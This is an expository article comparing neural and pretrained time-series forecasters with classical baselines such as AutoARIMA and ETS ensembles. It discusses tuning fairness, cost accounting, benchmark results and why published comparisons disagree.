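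His study covers only global models. A local ensemble also uses the sum of its members' compute, but a member such as Theta adds almost nothing.

### Equal tuning effort

Both sides complain about unequal tuning. After statistical methods did better in earlier comparisons, Makridakis and colleagues received emails and read posts arguing that the tests had not used the full power of deep learning. In the 2022 study they therefore tuned each network's design, training settings, data transformation and extra inputs together. Their search program used the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings, and scored each trial on the last part of the training data.

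That search also shows why trials can differ greatly in how much computing they require. Training could last from 64 to 2,048 rounds, with 32 to 1,024 batches per round and 32 to 256 samples per batch, so the largest combination processes 8,192 times as many samples as the smallest. Counting trials is even less meaningful between model families, because a single run of AutoARIMA already compares a dozen or more models for every series.

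A time limit that includes tuning is easier to apply to both networks and local methods. AutoGluon works with such limits, as in Sreedhara and Vanschoren's tests. Within the limit, a network can try more settings, while a local method that finishes early can test different history lengths or combine several models. Reporting the error after ten minutes, one hour and four hours would show whether a network needs a long search before it overtakes AutoETS. The machine must also be fixed, or the comparison will have the same problem as Nixtla's.

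Using default settings for every baseline takes less computation than tuning, but it rarely treats all methods alike. Ansari and colleagues left most of their baselines at the software's defaults, with no general tuning. They did help three of Chronos's competitors. They tried two training objectives for the networks PatchTST and DLinear and kept the better one, and they used validation to choose a setting of the pretrained model Moirai separately for each dataset.

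Ansari and colleagues' own model benefited from a different kind of search. They varied its size, training length, history length and share of synthetic training data, and measured the effects on the same benchmark datasets used in the main comparison. About 10% synthetic data gave the most consistent improvement, and the main models use that share. Developers who choose settings this way give their model tuning on the test data that its baselines did not get. They can avoid this by choosing settings on separate datasets and stating how many versions they trained.

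### Costs outside computation

Running N-HiTS on the M5 data for a year cost about $21 in Zanotti's study. An analyst paid $60 an hour earns that much in 21 minutes. For collections of this size, staff time can easily matter more than any difference in computing cost.

Model families need different amounts of human effort. Makridakis and colleagues say that flexible deep-learning frameworks take significant experience and time to tune. Pretrained models remove most of that work, and Ansari and colleagues present a simpler forecasting system as one of the main benefits of these models. Automatic local methods also need little tuning, but someone has to set the seasonal periods and decide what happens when a fit fails. An ensemble needs more maintenance because staff have to maintain every member.

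Licences can be free or expensive. Amazon distributes Chronos-Bolt under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows free commercial use, and the classical methods are available in free software. If a model is available only as a paid service, the evaluator should report the price per forecast and the date, since the provider can change the price and the model.

### A reporting table

A full account separates costs that occur once from those that recur. For an experiment with $R$ rounds of fitting and $K$ forecast origins,

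$$C=\frac{P}{U}+C_{\text{tune}}+R\,C_{\text{fit}}+K\,C_{\text{forecast}}+C_{\text{failed}}.$$

The last term is easy to forget because a failed run leaves no forecast in the results. For example, AutoARIMA's four failed tasks in *fev-bench* may have used up to 384 core-hours.

Running times also need a clear starting point, because the first forecast can take much longer than later ones if the software has to load a model or compile code. Classmethod's *I tried running and comparing time series foundation models on DGX Spark* separates the first run from later ones. For Chronos-2, it reports a median of 6.5 milliseconds, a 95th percentile of 6.7 milliseconds and a peak GPU memory of 0.255 gigabytes. Readers can use the memory figure to check whether the model would fit on their own hardware.

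The table below applies these rules to an imaginary experiment with 20,000 monthly series and four forecast origins, using invented figures throughout. A core-hour costs $0.05, and a GPU-hour costs $1.00, including the GPU's host machine. The local ensemble averages the forecasts of AutoARIMA, AutoETS and Theta. The evaluator refits both the ensemble and the network at every origin.

| | Local ensemble | Network trained on the collection | Pretrained model |
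|---|---|---|---|
| MASE | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Difference from local ensemble (95% margin) | | −0.01 (±0.01) | −0.02 (±0.01) |
| Hardware | 32 cores | One GPU | One GPU |
| Pretraining, paid by the developer | None | None | 500 GPU-hours |
| Tuning | 28 core-hours (two history lengths) | 5.00 GPU-hours (20 trials) | 0.45 GPU-hours (three history lengths) |
| First fit | 14 core-hours | 0.25 GPU-hours | None |
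| Refitting at three later origins | 42 core-hours | 0.75 GPU-hours | None |
| Forecasting at four origins | Negligible | 0.04 GPU-hours | 0.60 GPU-hours |
| Failed runs | 2 core-hours (40 fits stopped after three minutes, replaced by Theta) | 0.20 GPU-hours (one crashed trial) | 0.10 GPU-hours (out of memory once) |
| Total for the user | 86 core-hours | 6.24 GPU-hours | 1.15 GPU-hours |
| Wall-clock time | 2 h 41 min | 6 h 14 min | 1 h 9 min |
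| Computing cost | $4.30 | $6.24 | $1.15 |
| Next month's forecast, with refitting | 26 min, $0.70 | 16 min, $0.26 | 9 min, $0.15 |
| Staff time | 3 hours | 12 hours | 2 hours |
| Licences | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The network costs more than the local ensemble over the whole experiment but less for next month's forecast, because tuning and the crashed trial account for 83% of its computing. The pretrained model is cheapest for the user, but it would cost $501.15 if all 500 hours of pretraining were charged to this experiment. If the pretraining cost is spread across uses, the model becomes cheaper than the network after 99 uses and cheaper than the local ensemble after 159.

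At $60 an hour, staff time adds $180 for the local ensemble, $720 for the network and $120 for the pretrained model. Doubling the price of computing would raise each total by less than 3%.

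## What happens to neural gains when strong baselines are included?

Neural forecasters usually keep only part of their advantage when a comparison includes strong baselines, and in the 2018 tests most had no advantage. The best pretrained models of 2025 and 2026 still lead clearly on large, mixed benchmarks, but on monthly economic data they perform about as well as well-fitted local methods.

### Early results, 2018 to 2023

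Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018), in *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, compared eight statistical methods with ten machine-learning methods, several of them neural networks, on 1,045 monthly series from the M3 competition. As a group, the statistical methods were more accurate on both error measures and at every horizon. The main objection is that each network was trained as a local model, on a single series of at most 126 observations, so it could not learn from other series.

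In *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting*, Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2019) replied that such samples were too small. They repeated the comparison on 90 series with at least 1,000 observations each, gradually increasing the amount of training data. Statistical methods led on small samples, but machine-learning methods such as random forests overtook them on larger ones. This result is weak evidence about monthly business data, which rarely have such long histories.

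M4 showed how much a network could gain by learning across series. None of the six entries that used machine learning alone beat Comb, the average of three kinds of exponential smoothing, and only one beat the seasonally adjusted naive forecast. The winner was a hybrid by Slawek Smyl, in which each series had its own exponential smoothing parameters and a recurrent neural network learned from many series at once. Its overall weighted average, where lower is better, was 0.821, compared with 0.898 for Comb. N-BEATS, a purely neural model, later reached 0.795, but its developers averaged 180 trained networks and the outcomes were already public.

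In the M5 competition, which used Walmart's daily sales, most of the leading entries relied on boosted trees trained across products. The winning entry's error was 22.4% lower than the best benchmark's, a form of exponential smoothing, and only 7.5% of the 5,507 teams beat that benchmark. The gains were much smaller for individual products in individual stores than for total sales. M5 is therefore good evidence for global models that use prices and calendar data, but weaker evidence for neural networks.

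By then many new networks were transformers, the architecture behind large language models. *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared several published ones with a single linear layer that maps recent values directly to the forecast. The linear models had lower errors in nearly every case across nine datasets. However, four of the nine come from the same two electrical power transformers, sampled at different intervals. Shchur and colleagues note that critics have faulted this group of datasets for including too many similar ones and for unrealistic test set-ups. PatchTST, a transformer that reads the history in blocks, soon outperformed the linear models on the same data.

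### Pretrained networks on competition data

Olivares and colleagues tested whether pretraining changes the result on the data where statistical methods have historically done best. They trained versions of N-BEATS, MQCNN, PatchTST and Chronos-Bolt on 1.58 billion retail series plus synthetic data, then compared them with AutoARIMA and the four-method statistical ensemble on 15 datasets from the M1, M3, M4 and tourism competitions. These datasets contain about 105,000 series, none of which were used in training.

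They report that AutoARIMA or the ensemble had the lowest error, measured by a scaled version of CRPS, on 11 of the 15 datasets. On monthly tourism data, the ensemble scored 0.082 and the best retrained network 0.122. However, their results table shows that a retrained network had lower error than the statistical methods on six datasets, by 0.002 or less on three of them, so the statistical methods had the lowest error on at most nine.

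When the comparison also includes pretrained models published by other developers (TimesFM, Moirai, TabPFN and the original Chronos-Bolt), the statistical methods have the lowest error on only three datasets: monthly tourism and two groups of M3 series. Olivares and colleagues discount these pretrained models' results because the training data included competition series. For example, TimesFM, which had trained on M4, scored 0.066 on M4's monthly series, while both statistical methods scored 0.096.

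Their conclusions about point forecasts are harder to accept. They write that no neural forecaster has the lowest MASE on any dataset and that the statistical methods lead by 20% overall. Yet in their own table, the retrained PatchTST beats both AutoARIMA and the ensemble on nine of the 15 datasets. When each dataset is weighted by its number of series, PatchTST's average MASE is 0.778, about 5% better than the ensemble's 0.821. Some figures in the text also differ from those in the table. The evidence therefore supports the statistical methods only for probabilistic forecasts.

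The main objection to the design is that the networks were trained on shop sales and synthetic series, then tested on economic, demographic and industrial series. Adding the synthetic data improved N-BEATS by 7%, so a different training corpus might have improved the networks further. The classical methods were also handicapped, because the seasonal period was set to 1 for daily and weekly data. The results show that pretraining on a huge corpus does not guarantee an advantage over AutoARIMA in another field, but they are weaker evidence about models pretrained on a broad mixture of series.

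### How much of the gain survives on a broad benchmark

*fev-bench* covers energy, retail, cloud computing, health, transport, nature and economics. Chronos-2 has a skill score of 47.3% on scaled quantile loss, compared with 21.3% for AutoARIMA and 20.7% for the statistical ensemble. On MASE, which measures only the accuracy of the point forecast, Chronos-2 scores 35.5%, AutoARIMA 11.6% and the statistical ensemble 16.4%.

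All these scores use seasonal naive as the baseline. Because they come from geometric means, a reader can convert them to a stronger baseline. If $S_A$ is the model's skill score and $S_B$ the baseline's, the model's reduction in error relative to that baseline is

$$S_{A\mid B}=1-\frac{1-S_A}{1-S_B}.$$

The table applies this formula to the published MASE scores. CatBoost, a boosted-tree model, is trained on each dataset, as are the last three networks.

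| Model | Error reduction from seasonal naive | From AutoARIMA | From statistical ensemble | From CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 (pretrained) | 35.5% | 27.0% | 22.8% | 15.5% |
| TiRex (pretrained) | 30.0% | 20.8% | 16.3% | 8.3% |
| Chronos-Bolt (pretrained) | 26.5% | 16.9% | 12.1% | 3.7% |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 20.5% | 10.1% | 4.9% | −4.2% |
| PatchTST | 18.4% | 7.7% | 2.4% | −6.9% |
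| DeepAR | 17.5% | 6.7% | 1.3% | −8.1% |

A paper that compared DeepAR only with seasonal naive could report a gain of 17.5%. That gain almost disappears against the statistical ensemble, and CatBoost is better than DeepAR. Chronos-2 keeps nearly two-thirds of its gain over seasonal naive when compared with the ensemble, and over two-fifths when compared with CatBoost.

The networks compare better with the baselines on probabilistic forecasts. The Temporal Fusion Transformer's scaled quantile loss is 14.5% lower than the ensemble's and 12% lower than CatBoost's. Much of what these networks add is therefore a better estimate of uncertainty.

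Some of the advantage of the pretrained models Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS comes from their use of external variables such as prices, holidays or weather. Shchur and colleagues ran both models with and without these variables on 42 tasks that have them. Chronos-2's skill score was 47.0% with the variables and 40.9% without them, and TabPFN-TS's was 42.5% and 34.1%. Without external variables, Chronos-2 would have scored about 44.8% instead of 47.3% on the full benchmark, so they explain only a small part of its lead over AutoARIMA. Letting Chronos-2 forecast related series jointly helped even less, raising its score on 35 tasks from 54.4% to 55.0%.

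Several of the benchmark's creators also developed Chronos-2, which is a possible conflict of interest, but TiRex, from a different group, also has a large lead over every statistical method. The shortened histories and capped seasonal periods are a more serious concern, because they weaken the local models most on the five-minute and one-minute data. The published scores do not show how much of the gap AutoARIMA would have closed without those limits.

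### How much data a classical method needs to catch up

Jerome and Simon looked for the smallest amount of training data a classical method needs to match the best pretrained model. They tested six versions of Chronos-Bolt, Moirai and Lag-Llama against seasonal naive, AutoETS, AutoARIMA and boosted trees on 30 datasets. They trained the classical methods on 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% or all of the available training data.

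On 16 datasets, the best pretrained model was ahead at every training size that the classical methods could use. A classical method caught up on six datasets with no more than 5% of the data, and on the other eight with between 20% and all of the data. On two of those eight, a pretrained model regained the lead with the full data, so pretrained models finished ahead on 18 datasets.

The results for "every training size" do not show how the methods compare when only 5% of the history exists, because the pretrained models could read the history immediately before each test period, up to their own limits, whatever the training size. The classical methods could also use that history when forecasting, but their parameters came from the smaller training set. The comparison matches a situation in which the data exist but nobody wants to spend time fitting a model.

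AutoARIMA and AutoETS also had a limit of 200 training observations and a maximum seasonal period of 24. For hourly data, 200 observations cover just over eight days, which is too little to learn how weekdays differ from weekends. The 30 datasets divide clearly at this limit:

| Training data available | Datasets | Pretrained model ahead with all data | Classical method ahead with all data |
|---|---|---|---|
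| Up to 200 observations | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| More than 200 observations | 22 | 16 | 6 |

The 200-observation limit may not fully explain this pattern. Most of the eight short series are monthly or quarterly, while many of the long ones are hourly or faster, and the limit did not apply to the boosted trees or seasonal naive. Still, the classical methods did best where AutoARIMA and AutoETS could train on all the available data.

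Because each collection is averaged into one series, some of the results come from very few forecasts. The averaged M3 quarterly series has 44 observations, so its last fifth fits only one eight-quarter test. In that test, Chronos-Bolt had a MASE of 0.279 and AutoARIMA had 0.564. On the averaged M3 monthly series, AutoARIMA won by a larger margin, 0.602 against 2.061, also in a single test. Neither result is reliable evidence about the hundreds of separate series in those collections.

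Jerome and Simon also compared the best of six pretrained models with the best of four classical methods, choosing both after seeing the errors. A user has to choose beforehand, and choosing from six candidates rather than four slightly favors the pretrained models. Fine-tuning did not reliably improve the pretrained models. A common low-compute method lowered the error by more than 5% on 3 datasets and raised it by more than 5% on 11.

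### TimesFM-3 on simulated and recent data

Ebrahim and colleagues avoided two of these problems by keeping the series separate and giving the classical methods the full histories. They compared TimesFM-3 with five classical methods on 36 combinations of simulated process and length, which gave 180 comparisons. TimesFM-3 was better in 113 of the 132 comparisons that were statistically significant. Its results against AutoARIMA were much closer. It was significantly better in 11 comparisons and significantly worse in nine, and the other 16 showed no significant difference.

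TimesFM-3's main advantage was that it never failed badly. In every combination, its average error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method. AutoARIMA's ratio reached 2.22, on the two-year seasonal series, and Theta's reached 4.69. Other pretrained models were less dependable than TimesFM-3, with maximum ratios of 2.18 for TimesFM-2.5, 2.24 for TiRex, 2.75 for Chronos-2 and 3.06 for Chronos-Bolt.

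AutoARIMA was more accurate than TimesFM-3 where it had enough data to estimate a seasonal pattern. On series from the seasonal ARIMA process with at least four yearly cycles, its error was 21% to 24% lower. AutoARIMA searches the family of models that this process belongs to, which gives it an advantage it may not have on real data.

On real data the differences were smaller. The table gives the mean MASE for M4's monthly test period when the models used the last two years, the last four years or all of each series' history. The last column is for 101 US economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, which is after TimesFM-3's documented training data ends.

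| Method | M4, last 24 months | M4, last 48 months | M4, full history | US economic series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.929 | 0.607 |
| TiRex | 1.027 | 0.956 | 0.916 | 0.556 |
| AutoARIMA | 1.175 | 1.019 | 0.939 | 0.540 |
| Mean of Theta, AutoETS and AutoARIMA | 1.096 | 0.955 | 0.929 | 0.556 |

With two years of history, TimesFM-3's error is 11% lower than AutoARIMA's. With the full history, typically 23 years, the difference is 1%, and the simple average of local methods ties with TimesFM-3. Four of the 2018 competition entries had a lower overall weighted average than any of the five pretrained models. TimesFM-3 scored about the same as the entries that finished fifth to seventh.

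On the recent economic series, AutoARIMA had the lowest average error, but its difference from TimesFM-3 was not statistically significant. A few series account for much of the gap. For example, TimesFM-3 extended the 2024 interest-rate cuts much too far. The two models' median errors were close, at 0.426 and 0.411. All 101 series come from one economy and cover the same 18 months, so the order could be reversed in a different year.

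The simulations are a poor guide to which method will perform best on a particular real series. Ebrahim and colleagues used the ten most similar simulated series to predict TimesFM-3's performance relative to AutoARIMA on each M4 series. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.06, and the predictions were no better than guessing the same value every time. The simulations are more useful for finding conditions in which a method fails, such as when a seasonal model has two years of data.

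### Current leaderboards

Pretrained models have recently taken the top places on the main public benchmarks. When *GIFT-Eval* appeared in 2024, its developers at Salesforce found that PatchTST, trained separately on each dataset, was the most accurate model overall, followed by the pretrained Moirai Large.

The lead has changed several times in 2026. In the spring, IBM Research announced that its FlowState model led *GIFT-Eval* for point forecasts and its PatchTST-FM led for probabilistic forecasts, each within a restricted category of entries. In July, *RacineCast-1* reported first place for a fixed weighted average of four pretrained models. On 31 August, Google Research's *TimesFM-3* claimed to significantly outperform other models on the major benchmarks.

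The most recent claim is in Mistral's *Introducing Timestral*, published on 15 October 2026. Timestral is a family of four pretrained models. Mistral reports that the largest, with 209 million parameters, ranks first among pretrained zero-shot models on *GIFT-Eval*, *It's TIME* and *fev-bench*, ahead of the 330-million-parameter TimesFM-3. Mistral compared Timestral with 83 entries on *GIFT-Eval*, 35 on *It's TIME* and 37 on *fev-bench*.

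These announcements rank pretrained models against each other but don't show how far they are from a strong local baseline. A new leader can be only slightly better than the old one. The published *fev-bench* scores are more informative here because they include the statistical ensemble and boosted trees. If Timestral is more accurate than Chronos-2 on that benchmark, it leads the ensemble by at least 33% on scaled quantile loss.

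### When local models lose to a naive forecast

Cloud-computing data are the clearest case in which a local baseline can be less accurate than a naive forecast. The *BOOM leaderboard* ranks forecasters on measurements that companies use to monitor their software and servers. It divides each forecaster's error by the naive forecast's error, so a score above 1 is worse than naive.

| Model | MASE | CRPS |
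|---|---|---|
| Toto (pretrained) | 0.617 | 0.375 |
| Moirai 1.1 Base (pretrained) | 0.710 | 0.428 |
| Chronos-Bolt Base (pretrained) | 0.726 | 0.451 |
| AutoARIMA | 0.824 | 0.736 |
| AutoETS | 0.842 | 1.975 |
| Naive | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| AutoTheta | 1.123 | 1.018 |

AutoTheta loses to the naive forecast on both measures. AutoETS beats the naive forecast on point forecasts, but its CRPS is almost twice that of the naive forecast. The monitoring company Datadog developed both the benchmark and Toto, so the benchmark could favour Toto, but this does not explain why Moirai and Chronos-Bolt also do much better than AutoARIMA.

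The contrast between AutoETS's two scores suggests that its estimates of uncertainty are the problem. A server's load may jump for a few minutes and then return to its usual range, whereas an ETS model treats part of every surprise as a permanent change. If the model has an additive trend, the variance of its error after $h$ steps is

$$\sigma_h^2=\sigma^2\left[1+\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}(\alpha+\beta j)^2\right],$$

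where $\sigma^2$ is the variance one step ahead. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.01$, the standard deviation after 288 five-minute steps, or one day, is 36 times its one-step value. For a random walk it would be 17 times. The resulting intervals can be far wider than anything the server ever does, even when the central forecast is reasonable.

AutoETS has the same weakness on *fev-bench*, where 20 of the 96 datasets come from cloud computing. Its skill score is 2.3% on MASE but −26.8% on scaled quantile loss. A paper that used AutoETS as its only classical baseline on such data could report a large gain in probabilistic accuracy that would be much smaller against AutoARIMA or even seasonal naive.

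### Why the studies disagree

The description of the 2025 NeurIPS workshop *Recent Advances in Time Series Foundation Models* lists three benchmarks with different results. Pretrained models do better on GIFT-Eval, statistical models beat deep learning on single-variable series in OpenTS, and pretrained models perform about as well as networks trained on the target data in FoundTS. Most such disagreements come from differences in what the benchmarks contain and how they treat the baselines.

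Sampling frequency accounts for part of the disagreement. Yearly, quarterly and monthly series from M4 make up about 90% of the series that Olivares and colleagues tested, whereas most *fev-bench* tasks use data sampled weekly or more often. When Shchur and colleagues gave six frequency groups equal weight, Chronos-2's skill score fell from 47.3% to 44.1% and the ensemble's rose from 20.7% to 23.2%. Chronos-2 still kept most of its lead, with an error 27% lower than the ensemble's instead of 34%.

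A very short history favours pretrained models, which do not have to learn the seasonal pattern from it alone, while a longer one improves the local models' estimates. In a version of the simulation with randomly drawn parameters, each doubling of the history shifted the error ratio in AutoARIMA's favour by about 18% on the seasonal ARIMA process and 10% on the exponential smoothing process. Local models may lose this benefit on very long high-frequency series, because evaluators shorten the history to save time.

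Longer horizons do not consistently favour neural or classical methods either. Ebrahim and colleagues extended the forecasts in their simulation from 12 to 48 months. Excluding the process in which growth levels off, AutoARIMA's error over months 25 to 48 was at most 1.41 times the best method's, and TimesFM-3's was at most 1.80 times. On the excluded process, all three pretrained models they tested predicted a decline even though the series had settled near 200. TimesFM-3's average forecast fell to 128 by the last month.

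Yet Chronos-2 does well on *fev-bench*, where some horizons are 288 steps long. The number of seasonal cycles probably matters more than the number of steps. At five-minute intervals, 288 steps cover one day, and the model mainly has to reproduce a daily pattern, whereas 48 months cover four yearly cycles, and a small error in the trend becomes large over that time. Olivares and colleagues kept the original competition horizons for a related reason, arguing that forecasts 10 or 15 times longer than planners need have little practical relevance.

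External drivers matter most in retail and energy, where promotions, prices and weather can change demand abruptly. A benchmark that omits these variables removes an advantage of boosted trees and the few pretrained models that can use them. The M-competition data in Olivares and colleagues' tests had none, while 46 of the 100 *fev-bench* tasks include some kind of additional variable.

Studies also differ in what they average. Olivares and colleagues' weighted results mostly reflect M4, because M4 has most of the series. In *fev-bench*, a task with one long electricity series counts as much as a task with 30,490 retail products. Jerome and Simon score one averaged series per collection.

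The same model can look very good or very ordinary depending on the strength of the baseline. On the M4 sample, the same TimesFM-3 forecasts had an error 29% lower than seasonal naive's, 1% lower than AutoARIMA's, equal to that of the three-method average and 4% higher than that of the most accurate competition entry. The choice of baseline and data also explains how Nixtla and Amazon could reach opposite headline conclusions about Chronos from compatible results.

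### Which family is ahead on which data

Pretrained models have the clearest lead on data that is recorded hourly or more often and has regular daily patterns. In Jerome and Simon's study, these models were ahead at every training size on road traffic, electricity use and pedestrian counts. The exact margins are uncertain because of the limits on the classical methods, but pretrained models also lead on *fev-bench* and the *BOOM leaderboard*, which use different models and data.

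They also do better on short seasonal histories. On M4 series cut to 24 months, TiRex and TimesFM-3 beat every local method, including the three-method average. If the seasonal pattern is strong and the trend is weak, seasonal naive can do equally well with almost no computation.

Local methods do at least as well as neural ones on monthly economic series with four or more years of history. Averaging several local methods is safer than using any one of them, unless the seasonal pattern drifts so much that most of them fail. AutoARIMA was the best choice in the simulations when the seasonal pattern drifted. It was also less likely than TimesFM-3 to make large errors when forecasting more than two years ahead.

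Simple methods can also win on smooth, slowly changing series, even very long ones. Jerome and Simon found that seasonal naive beat the best pretrained model on exchange rates (1.615 against 1.742), ten-minute solar power (1.133 against 1.339) and weather (0.963 against 1.061). AutoARIMA won on one-minute wind power (0.230 against 0.269). These series change little from one observation to the next, so a more complex model may add little.

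For retail sales with known prices and promotions, the strongest candidates are boosted trees and pretrained models that accept those variables. A local method that uses only past sales cannot account for an upcoming promotion. In the simulations, neither family had a real advantage over simple summaries of past sales for products that sell only occasionally.

The case for neural forecasters is weakest for networks trained from scratch on each collection. On *fev-bench*, these networks produce better probabilistic forecasts than the local methods, but their point forecasts are barely better than the statistical ensemble's and worse than CatBoost's. Chronos-2 beats them on both measures without any training by the user.

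In a large collection of unlike series, nobody can check each forecast, so avoiding failures may matter more than having the lowest error on any one kind of series. TimesFM-3 was the most dependable method in the simulations at horizons of up to two years, but its licence does not allow commercial use. TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2 are free for companies to use, but both had larger worst-case errors than TimesFM-3. In the simulations, their worst cases were about as bad as AutoARIMA's or worse.

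## Why do expert forecasters distrust comparisons without strong baselines?

Rob Hyndman, co-author of the AutoARIMA procedure, complains mainly that papers on pretrained forecasting models "routinely compare against under-tuned or de-ensembled versions of classical methods" and then claim to beat them. In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims* (2026), he says these models have changed how organisations produce forecasts but have not yet been shown to improve accuracy. He relies on *LLMs and Foundational Models* (2024), an article by the forecasting researcher Christoph Bergmeir. By Hyndman's account, Bergmeir checked the published results and often found them far weaker than claimed, with statistical baselines that were poor, missing or selective. In a talk the same year, *Fundamental limitations of foundational forecasting models* (2024), Bergmeir argued that training on more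 data does not always help and that common evaluation practices obscure this.

The case for distrust has four premises:

- Simple methods have often matched complex ones.
- Authors tune their own model more than its rivals.
- A missing baseline is more likely to be one that would have won.
- Beating other neural models shows nothing about forecasting skill.

Some of these rest on much better evidence than others.

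### Simple methods have often matched complex ones

This premise has the strongest support. Statistical methods led the 2018 tests, and a single linear layer later beat several published transformers. Saqur and colleagues compared the published errors of about 20 neural models with those of a plain autoregression on the four ETT datasets, which come from two electrical power transformers. The table averages each model's mean squared error over the four datasets and four horizons.

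| Model | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Tiny Time Mixers, version A (pretrained) | 0.332 |
| Autoregression, order chosen automatically | 0.336 |
| TimeMixer++ | 0.349 |
| DLinear (linear model), as first published | 0.370 |
| iTransformer | 0.384 |
| PatchTST | 0.397 |
| TimesFM (pretrained, zero-shot) | 0.411 |
| DLinear, as rerun in a later paper | 0.446 |

Most of these error figures come from other papers with different set-ups, so the ranking of the neural models is unreliable. The important result is that the autoregression is within 2% of the best neural model.

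Saqur and colleagues attribute such results to regular cycles in the standard datasets. Suppose a series is the sum of a repeating pattern and a slowly changing remainder:

$$X(t)=P(t)+T(t),\qquad P(t)=P(t+w).$$

When a series repeats a stable cycle of length $w$, a model that can copy the last cycle captures most of what anyone can forecast. In the weather data, which is recorded every ten minutes, the temperature's autocorrelation peaks at a lag of 141 steps in the training period and 140 in the test period, both close to the 144 steps in a day. Saqur and colleagues want benchmarks to include more series with structural breaks, changing volatility and drift, where copying the last cycle is not enough.

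Their explanation fits poorly with *fev-bench*, where pretrained models have a large lead on data with daily cycles. The benchmark shortens the histories and caps the seasonal periods of its statistical models, which may explain part of the difference. ETT also covers only two machines, so it is weak evidence about cyclical data in general.

Simple models do not always match neural networks on the standard datasets. *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (Moretti, Marisca and colleagues, 2026) compares two linear regressions with eight other models. On weather data, the regression fitted separately to each variable had the lowest squared error of the ten models but ranked eighth by absolute error. On electricity, traffic and solar data, the best network's squared error was 7% to 16% lower than the better regression's.

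### Do authors tune their own models more?

The evidence shows that rival models often perform worse in comparisons than they could, but not that authors deliberately neglect them. DLinear's average error in the table is 21% higher in a later paper's rerun than in the original publication. Weak tuning could explain the gap, but so could a shorter input window or different preprocessing. Saqur and colleagues had no rival network to promote, yet when they reran DLinear on two of the ETT datasets, their error was 10% higher than the published one.

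Tuning can greatly change the size of a claimed gain. *CometNet* (2025) introduces a neural forecaster, and its developers also tuned the rival models. The error of TimeMixer++ ranged from 0.474 to 0.726 depending on the learning rate, while CometNet's best was 0.391. CometNet's error is therefore 18% lower than that of the well-tuned rival and 46% lower than that of the badly tuned one. This is a counterexample to the charge that authors tune only their own models, although the rivals they tuned were all neural.

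In *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, Brigato et al. (2026) trained about 5,000 networks to tune eight models on 14 datasets. Small changes to the set-up or error measure were enough to undermine the belief that newly published models advance the state of the art. These results are good evidence that tuning and set-up affect rankings among networks. Showing that authors favour their own models would require comparing how many tuning trials they ran for their own model and for its rivals in each paper.

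"De-ensembling", or replacing a combination of models with a single one, can also weaken a baseline, including a neural one. Saqur and colleagues give the example of N-BEATS, a neural model whose published M4 result averages many networks. A later paper reported a single-network version, citing fairness. Saqur and colleagues ask whether Tiny Time Mixers, which also combines models, should then be de-ensembled too.

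### Would the missing baseline have won?

This premise is mostly suspicion. Let $p$ be the share of comparisons in which a strong baseline would win. Suppose authors omit it with probability $o_w$ when it would win and $o_l$ when it would lose. Among papers that omit it, the share in which it would have won is

$$\frac{p\,o_w}{p\,o_w+(1-p)\,o_l}.$$

Suppose a strong baseline would beat the new model in 30% of papers. If authors omit the baseline 80% of the time when it would win but only 40% of the time when it would lose, then it would win in 46% of the papers that omit it. If they omit it equally often in both cases, the figure stays at 30%. Omission is therefore a warning sign only if authors ran the baseline or could guess how it would do.

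Readers cannot see the results that authors left out. Researchers could estimate how often the missing baselines would win by running them for a random sample of papers, but Saqur and colleagues offer only examples. They also say they are criticising evaluation methods, not other researchers' intent or competence.

Papers may omit strong baselines out of convention, with no intent to hide them. *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (2026) describes how research on long-horizon forecasting settled on fixed datasets, two error measures and horizons such as 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps. Authors who adopt the usual results table will probably adopt its list of competing models too, and reviewers who know that table may ask only for the newest network. Moretti and colleagues add that recent papers often copy published results without rerunning the models, so a baseline missing from the first table can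 stay missing for years.

Fitting AutoARIMA to long hourly series takes enough compute to justify omitting it, and page limits can push baselines out of the main text. *Time-LLM* (2023), which adapts a language model for forecasting, includes AutoARIMA, AutoTheta and AutoETS in an appendix. It reports that Time-LLM beat all its competitors there, with a mean squared error more than 22% below the second best. However, including classical baselines does not by itself make a result reliable. Saqur and colleagues note that later attempts to reproduce Time-LLM's results have differed from the published ones.

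Neither cost nor page limits can explain a missing naive forecast, which needs no tuning, almost no computation and one row in a table.

Omitting a strong baseline makes a comparison less reliable even when the omission is innocent. If researchers did not select baselines by their results, the chance that the missing one would have won is $p$. Earlier comparisons suggest that $p$ is high for monthly economic series and lower for hourly traffic. A reader can therefore doubt a claimed improvement on monthly economic data without suspecting bad faith.

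### What does beating other networks show?

Saqur and colleagues describe several papers in which neural networks forecast daily exchange rates up to two years ahead and were compared only with other networks. Those comparisons showed very little, because the naive forecast beat all the networks.

A comparison between two networks can still be informative without a strong baseline if someone has compared the losing network with a good baseline elsewhere. Suppose network B's error is 20% lower than Theta's, and network A's is 10% lower than B's. If both comparisons used the same data and set-up, A's error is $0.9\times0.8=0.72$ times Theta's, or 28% lower. The calculation fails if the paper comparing A with B ran B badly, or if nobody compared B with Theta.

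DLinear is often the simple baseline in such comparisons, but it can be a weak one, as the ETT results show. A network that cut the rerun DLinear's error by 20% would still average an error of 0.356, 6% worse than the autoregression.

### Differences in design that baselines do not reveal

Moretti and colleagues agree that fair tuning and better datasets are necessary, but argue that these are not enough when models differ in several ways at once. Their earlier *What Matters* study showed that series-specific parameters can change a network's error more than its architecture does. The position paper includes a similar test of calendar information, such as the hour and day of the week.

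The original iTransformer uses calendar inputs and the original PatchTST does not. On the solar data, iTransformer had an error of 0.197 and PatchTST had 0.225, which makes iTransformer look 12% better. When PatchTST received the same inputs, its error fell to 0.196 and the difference disappeared.

Another experiment replaced the part of iTransformer that relates different series to each other with a simple layer that treats each series separately. The model's error on the solar data fell from 0.208 to 0.194, and its errors on the other three datasets barely changed. The component that supposedly distinguished the model was therefore not responsible for its accuracy.

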